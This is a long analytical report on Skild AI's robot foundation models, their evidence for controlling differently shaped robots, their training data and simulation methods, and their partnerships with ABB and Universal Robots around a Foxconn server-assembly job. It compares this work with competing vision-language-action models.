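Independent evidence supports a more modest claim. Pagliara and colleagues, most of them university researchers, write that bolting is among the hardest jobs to automate fully, particularly when a factory makes many products in small numbers. Existing automatic systems depend on complex fixtures and feeders designed for one product. Hannover Messe made a similar distinction in March between standardised work, where ordinary robots are economical, and work with frequent changeovers. Neither source gives a cost for a station like Foxconn's. Nvidia's reasons for wanting adaptable robots on test trays are consistent with both sources, but Nvidia is not independent of Skild.

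Whether automating the station is "extremely costly" depends mainly on how many trays Foxconn builds before the design changes, because fixtures and programming cost about the same for two hundred trays as for fifty thousand. The claim is easy to believe for a short run of test trays but rather doubtful for a tray in mass production.

Nvidia changes its designs quickly. In July 2026, it reported that production of Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, was ramping up. But the generations overlap, so a station built for Blackwell would not become useless as soon as the successor appeared. Wistron's new Texas plant, for example, started with Blackwell-based GB300 boards and was to add Vera Rubin products later, according to *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026). Nvidia also describes its rack specification as compatible across several generations, so equipment for assembling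 racks might last longer than equipment for trays.

Andrew Bell, Nvidia's head of hardware engineering, said in Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables* that a GB200 or GB300 tray has 50 or 60 cables and takes two to three hours to assemble. Early in production, there was only about a 20 percent chance of getting everything right the first time. The Vera Rubin tray has two cables and takes five minutes to assemble, with a 95 percent chance of being right. In its July post, Nvidia put that time at one minute.

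This helps Skild's argument in one way, since waypoints and fixtures for the old tray would be of little use on the new one. But it also shows that a manufacturer can get rid of awkward assembly work by redesigning the product. Nvidia says robots assemble the Vera Rubin tray without human help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. The article doesn't identify the robots or explain how they are programmed. With so few cables left to route, the robots may not need a general-purpose model.

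## How can one model control robots with different bodies?

A model can control different robots if it receives a description of each body or can infer the body from how it responds to commands. Skild's most detailed public evidence is for the second method and comes from robots that walk and roll. The evidence for robot arms is weaker and comes mostly from other research groups.

### Why a policy fails on another robot

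A policy learns what its commands do on the robots it trained with, and the same command can have a different effect on another body. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a reach of 1.21 metres for one research arm, the Franka Panda, and 0.76 metres for another, the OpenYAM. With both arms stretched out straight, turning the shoulder by one degree moves the Franka's gripper about 21 millimetres and the OpenYAM's about 13. A policy that learned this movement on one arm would therefore be off by about 8 millimetres on the other, and driving a screw can require an accuracy of 0.2 millimetres.

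Robots also differ in their number of joints, so the policy may need to output seven numbers for one robot and six for another. A camera mounted in a different place makes the same tray look different. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) points out that even two robots of one design don't match exactly, because manufacturing tolerances, payloads and calibration vary. A single robot also changes over the years as its motors wear and its sensors drift.

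Engineers often get around this by having the policy output where the gripper should go, while separate software calculates the joint angles for each arm. That works as long as both arms can make the same movement. In an example from Ai, Christensen and Su, one robot can shake a garment open, but a weaker one may have to unfold it slowly, step by step. Copying the first robot's gripper path would not help the second, which needs a different method.

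Two makes of industrial arm could probably follow much the same gripper path to lay a bar and drive screws, so the shortcut would handle much of the difference between them. It helps less once the tool touches something. In Fan and colleagues' settings, the Franka's joints are more than a hundred times as stiff as the OpenYAM's, so the same small position error would produce very different forces.

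### The two levels of the Skild Brain

Skild divides the work between two policies, according to its July 2025 post *Building the general-purpose robotic brain*. A slower policy chooses actions for handling objects and moving around, and a faster one turns those actions into joint angles and motor torques. In the Foxconn job, the slower policy might have the robot move the screwdriver to the next hole, and the faster one would keep adjusting the motors until the screwdriver reached it.

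This should make it easier to change robots. The hole is in the same place whichever arm is working, so much of what the slower policy has learned still applies, and the faster policy handles the arm's length and weight. The split is also practical because a large network may take too long to run every time the motors need a correction. Google DeepMind used a similar split in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), running a large model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot's own computer.

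Skild AI gave no size or speed for either policy and did not explain what the slower one passes to the faster one. It also hasn't said whether S1 keeps this design. The design doesn't solve the problem of different bodies, because the faster policy still has to control whatever robot it runs on. Skild's LocoFormer paper describes a policy that does this.

### How LocoFormer was trained

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy to control legged and wheeled robots it had never encountered. LocoFormer takes a target speed and outputs a target position for each joint, which is the kind of work Skild assigns to the faster policy. Skild hasn't said whether LocoFormer is part of the product.

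The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a higher numerical reward. Training took place entirely in simulation, on about 100,000 robots that a program had generated. They belonged to four families: two-legged, four-legged, and wheeled versions of each. Within each family, the program varied features including the joints and their order. None of the robots copied the exact dimensions of a commercial model.

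The program also varied the robots' mass, centre of mass, joint limits and how strongly their motors responded, over a much wider range than researchers normally use. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) compares a controller trained on one robot to a student who has memorised the answers to a test. A policy trained on 100,000 bodies can't memorise an answer for each one, so it has to learn how to work them out.

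Liu and colleagues fit all these robots into one network by using a shared list of joints, long enough for most legged robots on the market. Each place in the list stands for one joint, and the network uses the list both to read joint positions and to arrange its outputs. If the list had 30 places, a four-legged robot with 12 motors would use 12 of the outputs and leave the other 18 unused.

LocoFormer gets no description of the robot's limbs or weight. It has to infer them from the commands it recently sent and what happened next. For instance, if it sends a command to turn a wheel and the robot doesn't move, the wheel is probably jammed or missing.

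The reward was for following the speed command and staying upright, with penalties for things like using a lot of torque or moving jerkily. What makes the training unusual is how the researchers added the rewards up. A robot could fall, start again and keep its memory of the fall, and the policy's score was the total over all of its attempts:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,G_1+G_2+\dots+G_k\,],\qquad G_i=\gamma^{n_i}\,(r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\dots)$$

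Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J(\pi)$ is its score, and $k$ is the number of attempts, or trials, each robot makes. $G_i$ is what trial $i$ adds to the score, $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of that trial, and $n_i$ is the number of steps the robot took in earlier trials. The factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs and many generated robots, each with its own physics. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward across all of a robot's trials, averaged over all the robots.

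Suppose a cautious policy earns 5 points in every trial, or 20 over four trials. Another policy spends the first trial testing the robot's legs and falls over, earning only 2, but can then walk and earns 8 in each of the other three, for a total of 26. Training on the four-trial total favours the policy that learns about the robot's body, whereas training on single trials would favour the cautious one, because it scores higher in the first trial. These totals leave out the discount for later rewards.

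Liu and colleagues gave each robot a random amount of practice time, in which it could make as many attempts as would fit, and then a final trial. They kept practice and trials short at first and lengthened them later.

### Eighteen seconds of memory

A controller can learn from a fall only if its memory extends back to the fall. Earlier walking controllers typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history, or about 15 time steps for a policy that acts 50 times a second. That is long enough to detect a slippery floor but too short to figure out an unfamiliar body.

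LocoFormer is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. A transformer compares each item in its input with the others, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. Extending the history from 5 seconds to 18 would take about thirteen times as much computation. Liu and colleagues therefore used Transformer-XL, a version that cuts the history into segments and reuses its internal results from each segment in the next.

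Each layer of the network works on the results of the layer below. When a layer processes the current segment, it also uses the saved results from the previous segment. Those results already contain some information from the segment before it, so each extra layer extends the memory by one segment. With 6 layers and segments of 128 steps, the policy can use information from up to 6 × 128 = 768 steps before the current segment. Including the current segment's 128 steps, the total is 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

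The policy's memory is more detailed for recent steps than for older ones. On a real robot, it can directly access only the last 255 steps, or about 5 seconds, and anything older reaches it through the saved results.

LocoFormer's 18-second memory suits walking, because every stride gives new information about the robot's body. It would be short for the Foxconn job, which takes several minutes. At the same rate, three minutes is 9,000 steps, ten times what LocoFormer can hold. A robot that forgot which of the 16 screws it had driven would have to look to find out. Other researchers have worked on longer memories for robots that handle objects. *RoboTTT* (2026) describes a model with a history of about 8,000 steps and notes that recent robot foundation models use a single step or a short history.

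### The tests on unseen robots

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten real robot designs it had not been trained on: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two robots with wheels. Each robot ran in 1,000 simulated environments with rough ground and strongly varied physics. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot got towards a randomly placed goal, not the share of runs that succeeded.

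| Policy | What it had to go on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, one per robot | Training on that robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | Its own history | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer with no practice (zero-shot) | Its own history | 0.96 |
| Transformer told the robot's body | A description of the body and 64 steps of history | 0.78 |
| GRU | Its own history | 0.37 |

The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is an older kind of network that compresses its memory into a fixed-size summary. It had the same training as LocoFormer, so its low score suggests that the type of memory matters a great deal.

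The 0.78 average doesn't show that describing the body to a model works less well than letting it find out, because the policy with the description also had a much shorter memory of 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds, against LocoFormer's 896 steps. Its scores also varied widely between robots. It scored 0.94 on two humanoids and 0.99 on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, but 0.07 on TRON1, a biped without ankle joints. LocoFormer scored 0.87 on TRON1 initially and 0.96 after practice. Liu and colleagues did not test a policy with both the description and the long memory, which would have been a fairer comparison.

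The stronger result is that one network scored only 0.03 lower on average than ten specialist networks, each trained on the robot it was tested on. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a separate study, also supports training on many bodies. In its experiment with about 1,000 simulated robots, policies trained on more bodies did better on bodies they hadn't seen.

Liu and colleagues then ran the same policy on four real robots from the Chinese company Unitree: two humanoids and two quadrupeds, one of the quadrupeds with wheels. They also damaged or altered the quadrupeds. When they locked a knee, the robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking within two to three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, a quadruped stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began moving by swinging its thighs widely. The wheeled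 quadruped switched to walking when they locked its wheels and went back to rolling after they unlocked them.

The trial that most closely matched the idea behind the training used a quadruped that started upright on its hind legs. It had no ankle motors and stood on two small points, so it fell before the policy could infer what kind of body it was controlling. The policy kept the earlier falls in memory, and the robot walked on the third attempt. The researchers give no success counts for the real robots, so it is unclear how often the policy succeeds on them.

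Liu and colleagues name two limits. They had to design the robot generator by hand, which might be hard for other kinds of robot, and training took 500 times as much computing as training one specialist. They present this as a saving because the training covered 100,000 robots, but those robots exist only in simulation. A company with ten robot designs could train a specialist for each with a fiftieth of the computing.

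The *LocoFormer* project page (2025) also reports that, on some difficult bodies, the policy may not adapt to sudden changes quickly enough to keep the robot from falling. This is partly because a robot's body never changed during a training run.

### What this shows about arms

LocoFormer makes Skild's general idea more believable, but it is only indirect evidence about arms because it doesn't involve picking anything up. An error of two centimetres is usually harmless when a robot places its foot, but it would make a screwdriver miss the screw.

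LocoFormer's method of learning about its body is also poorly suited to assembly. A walking robot can learn how heavy it is by stumbling, and it loses only a few seconds if it falls, but a robot arm that tested its strength inside a tray of Blackwell chips could do expensive damage.

A model controlling a factory arm also has less need to infer the arm's structure, because the manufacturer knows the length of every link and the range of every joint and can supply them. The ability to adapt would be more useful for things a data sheet doesn't cover, such as a worn joint or a gripper that has started to slip.

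Skild may well have done more with arms than it has published. NVIDIA's customer case study *Robotics and Edge AI* lists robotic arms, humanoids and quadrupeds among the robots in Skild's simulations. But LocoFormer's training included no arms, and Skild has not reported a similar test in which one set of weights controls ten unfamiliar arms.

S1 doesn't fill that gap. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* presents the model as the successor to LocoFormer's approach and reports results on handling objects, but the tests used unfamiliar tasks, not unfamiliar robots. S1 does have to work across one difference between bodies, because its prompt can be a video of a person doing a task, which it must then carry out with a robot's arms. That doesn't show that the model could move from one make of arm to another.

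Pathak repeated the "omni-bodied" claim in an August 2026 interview for *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026), citing the results on robots that lose limbs. But those results came from an earlier model, and Skild had not yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids. "Omni-bodied" fairly describes Skild's goal and its research as a whole, but it has not yet been established for S1, the model Skild now sells as its best.

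The Houston line can't show whether one model can control robots with different bodies, because a station with one fixed pair of arms only tests whether the model is precise and reliable enough on those arms. A model could pass that test without working on any other robot, or fail it even if it can make a hundred other robots walk well. A better test would be to move the job to arms from another manufacturer and measure how much new data the model needs.

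The closest published counterpart to LocoFormer for arms comes from university researchers. Fan and colleagues aimed to generate a million simulated arms and ended up with about 800,000 that had completed at least one task. More than 84 percent of the candidate designs collided with themselves, and 97.5 percent of the rest could not grasp objects properly.

Unlike LocoFormer, the OmniAct policy gets a full description of the arm. For every joint, the input gives its position, the axis it turns around or slides along, and the joints it connects to. The positions are relative to each camera, so the network can relate the arm to the objects in the picture. The network then outputs a movement for each joint.

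In 2,000 simulated episodes with unfamiliar arms in unfamiliar scenes, OmniAct succeeded 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. That gap overstates π0.5's difficulty with unfamiliar arms, since it reached only 28.2 percent in a similar set of scenes on the Franka, an arm it had trained on. A policy trained on OmniAct's data but given no description of the arm is a more useful comparison, and it reached 57.9 percent.

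The description added only about five points in simulation, where the new arms tended to resemble some of the training arms. It seemed to matter far more on a real OpenYAM, which is smaller and lighter than nearly all the training arms. There, OmniAct moved an object to its target in 13 of 20 trials, while the policy without the description failed in all 20. On a real Franka, a more typical arm, the results were close, with OmniAct succeeding in 14 of 20 trials and the other policy in 11.

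The number of training bodies also mattered. OmniAct's success rate in simulation fell by 26.8 points when it was trained on an eighth of the arms. This agrees with the walking research and suggests that Skild's approach of training on many simulated bodies could work for arms. But the tasks were picking up, putting down, opening and closing objects, which are all much less exacting than driving a screw. Fan and colleagues also used only single arms and leave two-armed robots to future work. Their tests therefore didn't require arms to coordinate their forces, as two arms holding the same bar must.

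### The approach most competitors take

Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and many others build vision-language-action models, or VLAs. They start with a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it on recordings of robots until it can also output movements. The idea is that a model that can already recognize a screwdriver and interpret "tighten" has less to learn.

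*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence's newest design, combines a vision-language model of about 4 billion weights with an "action expert" of 860 million. The large part interprets camera images, joint positions and instructions. The small part uses the result to produce 50 steps of movement at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model plans again. This looks similar to Skild's two levels. The companies differ more in what they train their models on than in the models' outline, and Skild relies heavily on simulation.

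Zha (2026) writes in *LAP* that existing vision-language-action models (VLAs) remain "tightly coupled" to the robots they trained on and usually need expensive fine-tuning for others. The paper's own model, LAP-3B, succeeded more than half the time on robots it had not seen, but in Fan and colleagues' trials it failed all 20 times on the OpenYAM arm.

Google DeepMind has had more success moving skills between robots that its model was trained on. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), its Gemini Robotics Team trained one model on data from three robots: ALOHA, which has two light arms; a pair of Franka arms; and Apollo, a humanoid. The team then tested each robot on tasks found only in another robot's data. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. Adding data from the other robots helped, and so did a training method called Motion Transfer, which is meant to help the model learn what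 the robots' movements have in common. The method helped less on the humanoid, and the team suggests that it may work less well when bodies are very different.

Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence collected laundry-folding data mostly with small, light arms, and none with a pair of UR5e arms. The UR5e, an industrial cobot from Skild's partner Universal Robots, is longer and much heavier than the arms in the folding data. Their model, π0.7, still folded shirts with the UR5e arms at a success rate of 80 percent. It was guided by pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, generated by a separate image model.

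The researchers compared this with ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. The operators succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. They would presumably improve after a few attempts, and steering a robot is much harder than folding a shirt by hand, so this figure doesn't measure human performance in the ordinary sense. π0.7 also adapted its movements to the larger arm. People operating the small arms had usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits that arm better.

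Ai, Christensen and Su distinguish between testing a model on a robot that is entirely new to it and testing it on a new combination of a familiar robot and a task. π0.7 had already trained on data from the UR5e doing other tasks, such as putting a bag in a backpack, so the folding test was of the second, easier kind. LocoFormer had no data from any of its ten test robots. Their bodies were therefore less familiar to it than the UR5e was to π0.7, though its task was less delicate than folding.

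A factory would usually accept some preparation for a new robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If that holds for precise work, a customer might not care whether a model is strictly embodiment-agnostic. Parada also calls moving skills from one body to another "incredibly difficult", which is a useful corrective to the marketing of every company in this field, including Google's.

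### Do vision-language models know anything about action?

Skild AI argues that a VLA starts from the wrong kind of knowledge. In its July 2025 post, the company wrote that competitors take a vision-language model and "sprinkle in" less than 1 percent of real robot data. It compared the result to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it. Such a model can recognise and pick up a cup it has never seen, but it has learned little about how objects behave when a robot pushes, twists or drops them.

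This has some merit, because text and photographs contain almost no information about force, which is most of the difficulty in fastening a busbar. But the 1 percent figure is weak evidence, because even an enormous collection of robot recordings will be a small share of the data for a model trained on much of the web. The amount and variety of robot data matter more than the percentage. Skild adds real robot data mainly after pre-training, so its own share may also be small.

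The best evidence against Skild's argument comes from later results with models built on vision and language. Folding a shirt takes much more than recognising it, and π0.7 folded one using an arm that had never done the job, with a grip that suited that arm. A second result is even harder for Skild to explain. Fan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model not designed to control robots, operate their unfamiliar simulated arms. It succeeded 41 percent of the time, against 10 percent for π0.5 on the same kinds of task. The sample was small, and GPT-6 Astra needed up to 200 calls per attempt, far too many for a production line. Even so, a model with no knowledge of action could hardly have done that well.

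In a newer comparison, Skild AI reports that S1 completed 66 percent of the steps from a video prompt on tasks that were not in the training data, while a VLA with written instructions completed 9 percent. Skild built both models for the experiment, with the same data and the same architecture apart from the part that processes the prompt. The result is evidence that a video prompt can work better than written instructions for a new task. It doesn't show that starting from a vision-language model is a mistake, and it isn't evidence about whether one model can control different bodies.

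Skild's objection is strongest for precise work in contact with hard parts, which is the work in Houston. A robot handling cloth can be off by a centimetre and still succeed. In the screw-tightening trials by Yue and colleagues, π0.5 with ordinary training succeeded less than half the time. Gupta's accuracy figure for S1 is far higher, but it comes from a different job under conditions that Skild hasn't described. Skild has also published no test of S1 against π0.7.

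## Where does the training data come from, and what do ABB and Universal Robots add?

Skild trains its model on recordings of people steering robots, recordings from devices that people hold or wear, first-person video of people at work, and simulation. It also wants to add recordings from robots working for customers. ABB and Universal Robots matter mainly because they could supply the robots and the customers. Both have announced a good deal of work on training robots with AI since March 2026, but little of it visibly involves Skild.

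### Why there is no internet of robot data

A language model takes in text and produces text, so almost any page on the web is an example of what it has to do. A robot policy has to turn camera images and joint readings into movements, and hardly anyone has had a reason to record those together and post them online. The web has plenty of videos of people driving screws, but none of them contains the force on the screwdriver or the commands a robot would have to send to its motors.

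Factories have run robots for decades, but their records are of limited use as training data. A welding arm that follows one path all year produces nearly identical data, often with no camera images. Gupta told The Next Web that neither a single task nor a single type of robot yields enough data for a foundation model, which is why Skild pools data from every source it can get.

Recording new training data by hand is slow. NVIDIA estimates that a person would need 50 to 100 hours to collect 380 examples, or roughly 8 to 16 minutes for each. Its customer case study, *Skild AI*, contrasts this pace with the "billions of training samples" that AI systems need. The time needed to collect that many depends on what counts as a sample. If each time step counts, a robot recording 50 steps a second produces 180,000 samples an hour and reaches a billion in about 5,600 hours, or not quite three years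 of full-time work for one person. Variety is the harder problem, because a model trained on 5,600 hours of recordings from one bench would learn mostly about that bench.

Skild describes a catch-22 in which robots need data to become capable, but the data would come from installed robots, and customers will only install capable ones. In a 19 March post, the company proposed starting in factories and similar places, where conditions are fairly predictable, and using the data from there to prepare robots for hospitals, hotels and eventually homes.

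### The four sources

In its post introducing S1, Skild AI rated each source of training data on hardware proximity (how closely the data resembles what the working robot will sense and do), diversity (how many tasks, scenes and behaviours the data covers) and scalability (how cheaply Skild can collect more).

| Source | Hardware proximity | Diversity | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
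| Hand-held capture (UMI) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Teleoperation data comes closest to the final job because it can be recorded on the same model of robot that will do the work. With the AI Trainer, which Universal Robots (2026) launched in March with the data company Scale AI, the operator guides a "leader" robot through the task by hand while a "follower" robot copies the movement on the real parts. The operator can feel resistance through the leader, and the system records force along with motion and video. Many systems record only video. According to a March article in The Next Web (2026), this fails for screwing, pressing and inserting, where the robot has to respond to resistance. Every hour of teleoperation data also takes at least an hour of a person's time and the use of a robot.

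UMI stands for Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. A person uses it like a pair of tongs, so recording doesn't require a robot. Pathak described this category to Wessling as data-capture gloves. The UMI gripper can only make movements that a two-fingered robot gripper could also make, whereas a glove records the movements of five fingers, which most industrial arms don't have. Neither device records a robot's joint angles and motor forces or shows whether a robot arm would fit where the person's arm went.

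First-person video, which researchers call egocentric video, comes from a camera worn on the head or chest. Thousands of people can film themselves doing ordinary work in thousands of places. But the video contains no robot actions, so software has to estimate the hand's movements from the pictures and can at best guess at force. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a November post from the Conference on Robot Learning, describes two Nvidia tools for this. One reconstructs a hand's motion in three dimensions, and the other turns a video of a person into a demonstration by a simulated robot. Skild also uses ordinary internet video. According to Nvidia's case study, it extracts affordances from this video, meaning the ways an object can be handled, such as a mug by its handle.

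Gupta compared learning from video to watching Roger Federer play tennis, which doesn't make anyone play like him because people also have to practise. Skild's robots do most of their practising in simulation. The computer calculates every position, contact force and motor command there, so all of that data is available, but the simulation omits anything its builders didn't model.

Skild has given conflicting accounts of how diverse simulation is. The company rated it "Low" in the S1 post, but later the same month Wessling, summarising Pathak's description, called it "very diverse". Both may be right in different senses. A simulator can easily produce a million versions of one task with different lighting, weights and starting positions, but somebody has to build the objects and define success before it can produce a new task. By Skild's definition of diversity, which counts tasks and scenes,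 "Low" seems the better rating. That may not matter much for the Foxconn job, because one task with a million small variations is close to what the robot has to handle there.

Skild AI's emphasis also changed over 2026. Its March release described pre-training on internet video and simulation, with a small amount of real robot data added at the end. By August, Skild was calling reliance on a single source short-sighted and said it was scaling all four sources. NVIDIA, which makes the simulators, had concluded in its case study that the future of robotics lay "not in collecting more robot data", but Skild has apparently decided to collect more. It has not published the share of each source in S1's training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's skill came from simulation.

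Pathak told Wessling about "millions of hours" of data. Skild used a filtered part of that data, up to 100,000 hours, for the experiments in the S1 post. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to record that much by teleoperation. Skild wrote that for every dollar it spends on collecting data, it spends three on quality control, which includes checking each recording for precise movement, a coherent task and accurate labels.

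### How the simulation works

Skild hasn't described how it simulated the busbar job, if it did, but the tools would handle it roughly as follows.

An engineer first builds the scene in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator. The scene would include the two arms, the tray, the busbar and the screws, each with a shape, a weight and other properties such as friction. Isaac Lab, a companion program for robot learning, then makes thousands of copies that run at the same time on GPUs. It can vary each copy, so that in one the tray sits a millimetre to the left and in another the gripper is weaker.

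The policy controls the arms in every copy. At each time step, it outputs a movement, and the Newton physics engine calculates which objects are touching, how hard they push on each other and where they move next. The policy receives the new positions as its next observation. It is trained with reinforcement learning, as LocoFormer was. For example, it might receive a reward for fully seating a screw and a penalty for using too much force.

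Simulated metal tends to look too clean. Nvidia's Cosmos Transfer model can redraw a simulated recording with dimmer light, different surfaces or a cluttered background, following a written description. The arm's movements stay the same, so one recording can become many training examples that differ only in appearance. This helps a policy ignore a reflection on a shiny busbar. The redrawing adds no information about friction or force, and it could harm training if it shifted a screw hole by even half a millimetre.

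Finally, Skild tests the policy in simulation, moves it to a real robot and fine-tunes it. The March post says the robot data for fine-tuning is "not necessarily even from a real robot", so some or all of the job-specific data for the Foxconn demonstration may also have been simulated.

The main attraction of simulation is speed. According to NVIDIA's case study, Skild acquired "a millennium of experience within days". A thousand years is 365,000 days, so fitting it into five days would take 73,000 simulated robots running at normal speed, or 7,300 running ten times faster. Such numbers are realistic for simple scenes on many GPUs. In September, Skild reported a smaller but more specific figure for a version of S1 that plays soccer on real robots. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the policy first trained on drills based on human movements, then played against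 itself for more than 140 simulated years.

Simulation also lets robots practice failing. As NVIDIA points out, a robot has far more ways to fail than to succeed, and a company could never record them all on real machines. A simulated robot can drop a screw into a tray of chips ten thousand times, and the policy can learn what to do next. This is probably the best argument for simulation in Houston, where practicing such failures on real machines would destroy expensive hardware.

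However, simulation has a longer record with walking than with handwork. Docca describes the move from walking to handwork as the main theme of the November conference, with new tasks involving gears, cables and small components. In an example close to server work, a company called MicroAGI trains a light robot arm in Isaac Lab and Newton to swap Ethernet cables. Docca gives no success rate for this task.

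### Why screws are hard to simulate

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. ABB Robotics (2026) attributes it to differences in lighting, materials and environments. Lighting may well be the biggest factor for a robot that sorts boxes, but for one that drives screws, most of the loss comes from differences between simulated and real contact.

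A simulator calculates motion in small time steps. If it updates 200 times a second and the screwdriver descends at 20 millimetres a second, the tip moves 0.1 millimetres between updates. Many simulators notice a contact only once two objects overlap slightly, and then push them apart. An overlap of 0.1 millimetres makes no difference when a robot picks up a box, but it is half the 0.2-millimetre tolerance in the screw-tightening task that Yue and colleagues set. Smaller steps would help, but they take more computing, and the approach depends on running thousands of copies of the simulation quickly.

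The thread is even harder to simulate, because an ordinary 4-millimetre screw advances only 0.7 millimetres per turn and its thread touches the hole along a thin spiral. An engineer can leave out the thread and make the screw sink by a fixed amount per turn. This is fast and looks right, but a screw without a thread can't be cross-threaded, so the policy's training would never include one of the main faults of the real job.

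Friction varies too, since one screw may have a trace of oil and the next a rough coating. The usual remedy is to vary friction during training, as Liu and colleagues did with the weight and motor strength of their walking robots. That works for quantities the simulator includes, but varying friction can't make up for a screw thread the simulator leaves out.

The easiest way to measure the gap is to run one policy on the same task in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the success rates. The OmniAct tests by Fan and colleagues come fairly close to this. The policy, trained on simulated arms, succeeded about as often on two real arms as on unfamiliar simulated ones. That suggests the gap can be small for picking things up and putting them down, although the simulated and real tests didn't match exactly. It would be risky to assume the same for work with screws. Skild's posts on the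 Foxconn job don't give success rates for both simulation and real robots.

ABB claims that RobotStudio HyperReality, its new simulation software built with Nvidia's tools, can bridge the gap between simulation and reality "with up to 99 percent accuracy". It doesn't define accuracy, which could refer to the images, the robot's position or the share of assemblies that succeed. Segura went further and said that ABB and Nvidia had "removed the last barriers". Six months later, Skild and Nvidia were still developing new software to calculate how robots touch and grip solid objects, which suggests that the existing software wasn't good enough. Nvidia said the new software would soon become part of Newton.

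ABB's second figure, for positioning error, is more useful because it has a unit. Real arms differ slightly from their simulated versions because their links aren't exactly the designed length and bend a little under load. ABB says this can put an arm 8 to 15 millimetres from where the software expects it, and that its calibration method, Absolute Accuracy, cuts the error to about 0.5 millimetres. That is still more than twice the 0.2 millimetres in Yue and colleagues' screw test, so a path perfected in simulation would miss some holes even on a well-calibrated arm unless a camera or force sensor corrected the remaining error. This supports Skild's choice of a policy that reacts to what it senses, although a conventional program can also use a camera.

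### What integration means for a robot arm

In making the case for the partnerships to Sriram, Pathak cited the "hundreds of thousands" of robots that manufacturers already have in the field. The number is plausible, since Universal Robots alone cites more than 100,000 industrial deployments. But Gupta told The Next Web in August that companies have to deploy robots "one by one" and that this is very slow.

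Most robots already in factories won't send Skild any data. An arm bought in 2020 to load a lathe probably has no suitable camera and no computer that can run a large model, and its owner may be happy with it as it is. The owners of these robots are better understood as possible customers. Skild reports "hundreds" of robots running its software, and even a thousand would be half a percent of the 200,000 installed.

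To run the Skild Brain, an arm needs cameras and a computer such as Nvidia's Jetson, connected to the robot's controller, which drives the motors and enforces the maker's limits on speed and force. The model has to read joint positions from the controller and send back commands many times a second. An ordinary robot program doesn't need such a fast connection, because the controller already stores the whole path.

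If a robot's controller accepts only target positions, the manufacturer's software decides how much force the motors use to reach them. A model that outputs torques would need more direct access to the motors, which Universal Robots offers as Direct Torque Control. According to Teradyne Robotics, Universal Robots' newer operating software, PolyScope X, also lets other companies install packaged programs and supports ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between the parts of a robot. Skild could probably connect its model to a Universal Robots arm without much help from the manufacturer.

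ABB was at an earlier stage in March. It was "assessing the potential" of building Jetson into its OmniCore controller, so it hadn't yet committed to putting the necessary computer inside its robots. Skild could still place a Jetson next to the controller, but the customer or an installer would then have to connect and maintain it.

Neither manufacturer has explained which of these arrangements it has in mind for Skild. The March post calls integration into the two companies' products "our goal". The Next Web wrote in August that the companies "are embedding" the model, but gave no product name, date or technical detail.

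### What the two companies have shown since March

On 16 March, the day Skild announced the partnership, Universal Robots issued its own release about AI at the GTC conference. It introduced the AI Trainer and a demonstration in which two Universal Robots arms packed a smartphone. The demonstration used a model from Generalist AI, an American competitor of Skild. Universal Robots called Generalist "a UR preferred model partner" and didn't mention Skild in the release.

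The pattern continued in June at Automate, a trade fair in Chicago. Teradyne Robotics, the parent group of Universal Robots, listed about ten demonstrations, and two of the arms again ran Generalist's model. Another pair used software from Cambrian to find copper cables and plug them into server racks, work similar to what Skild wants to do for Foxconn. Teradyne Robotics said customers could already buy the applications on display. Its list didn't include Skild, and ABB Robotics' preview of the fair, which was mostly about a new cobot called PoWa and HyperReality, doesn't mention Skild either.

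In September, Universal Robots introduced Gen 7, which Begg (2026), in *Universal Robots Launches Gen 7 Platform for AI-Ready Industrial Automation*, described as a redesign of its robots "from controller to tool flange" for use with AI. By early December, another supplier, Inbolt, was using the new controller. Wessling (2026), in *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller*, reported that Inbolt's camera software could guide the arms in jobs including screwdriving.

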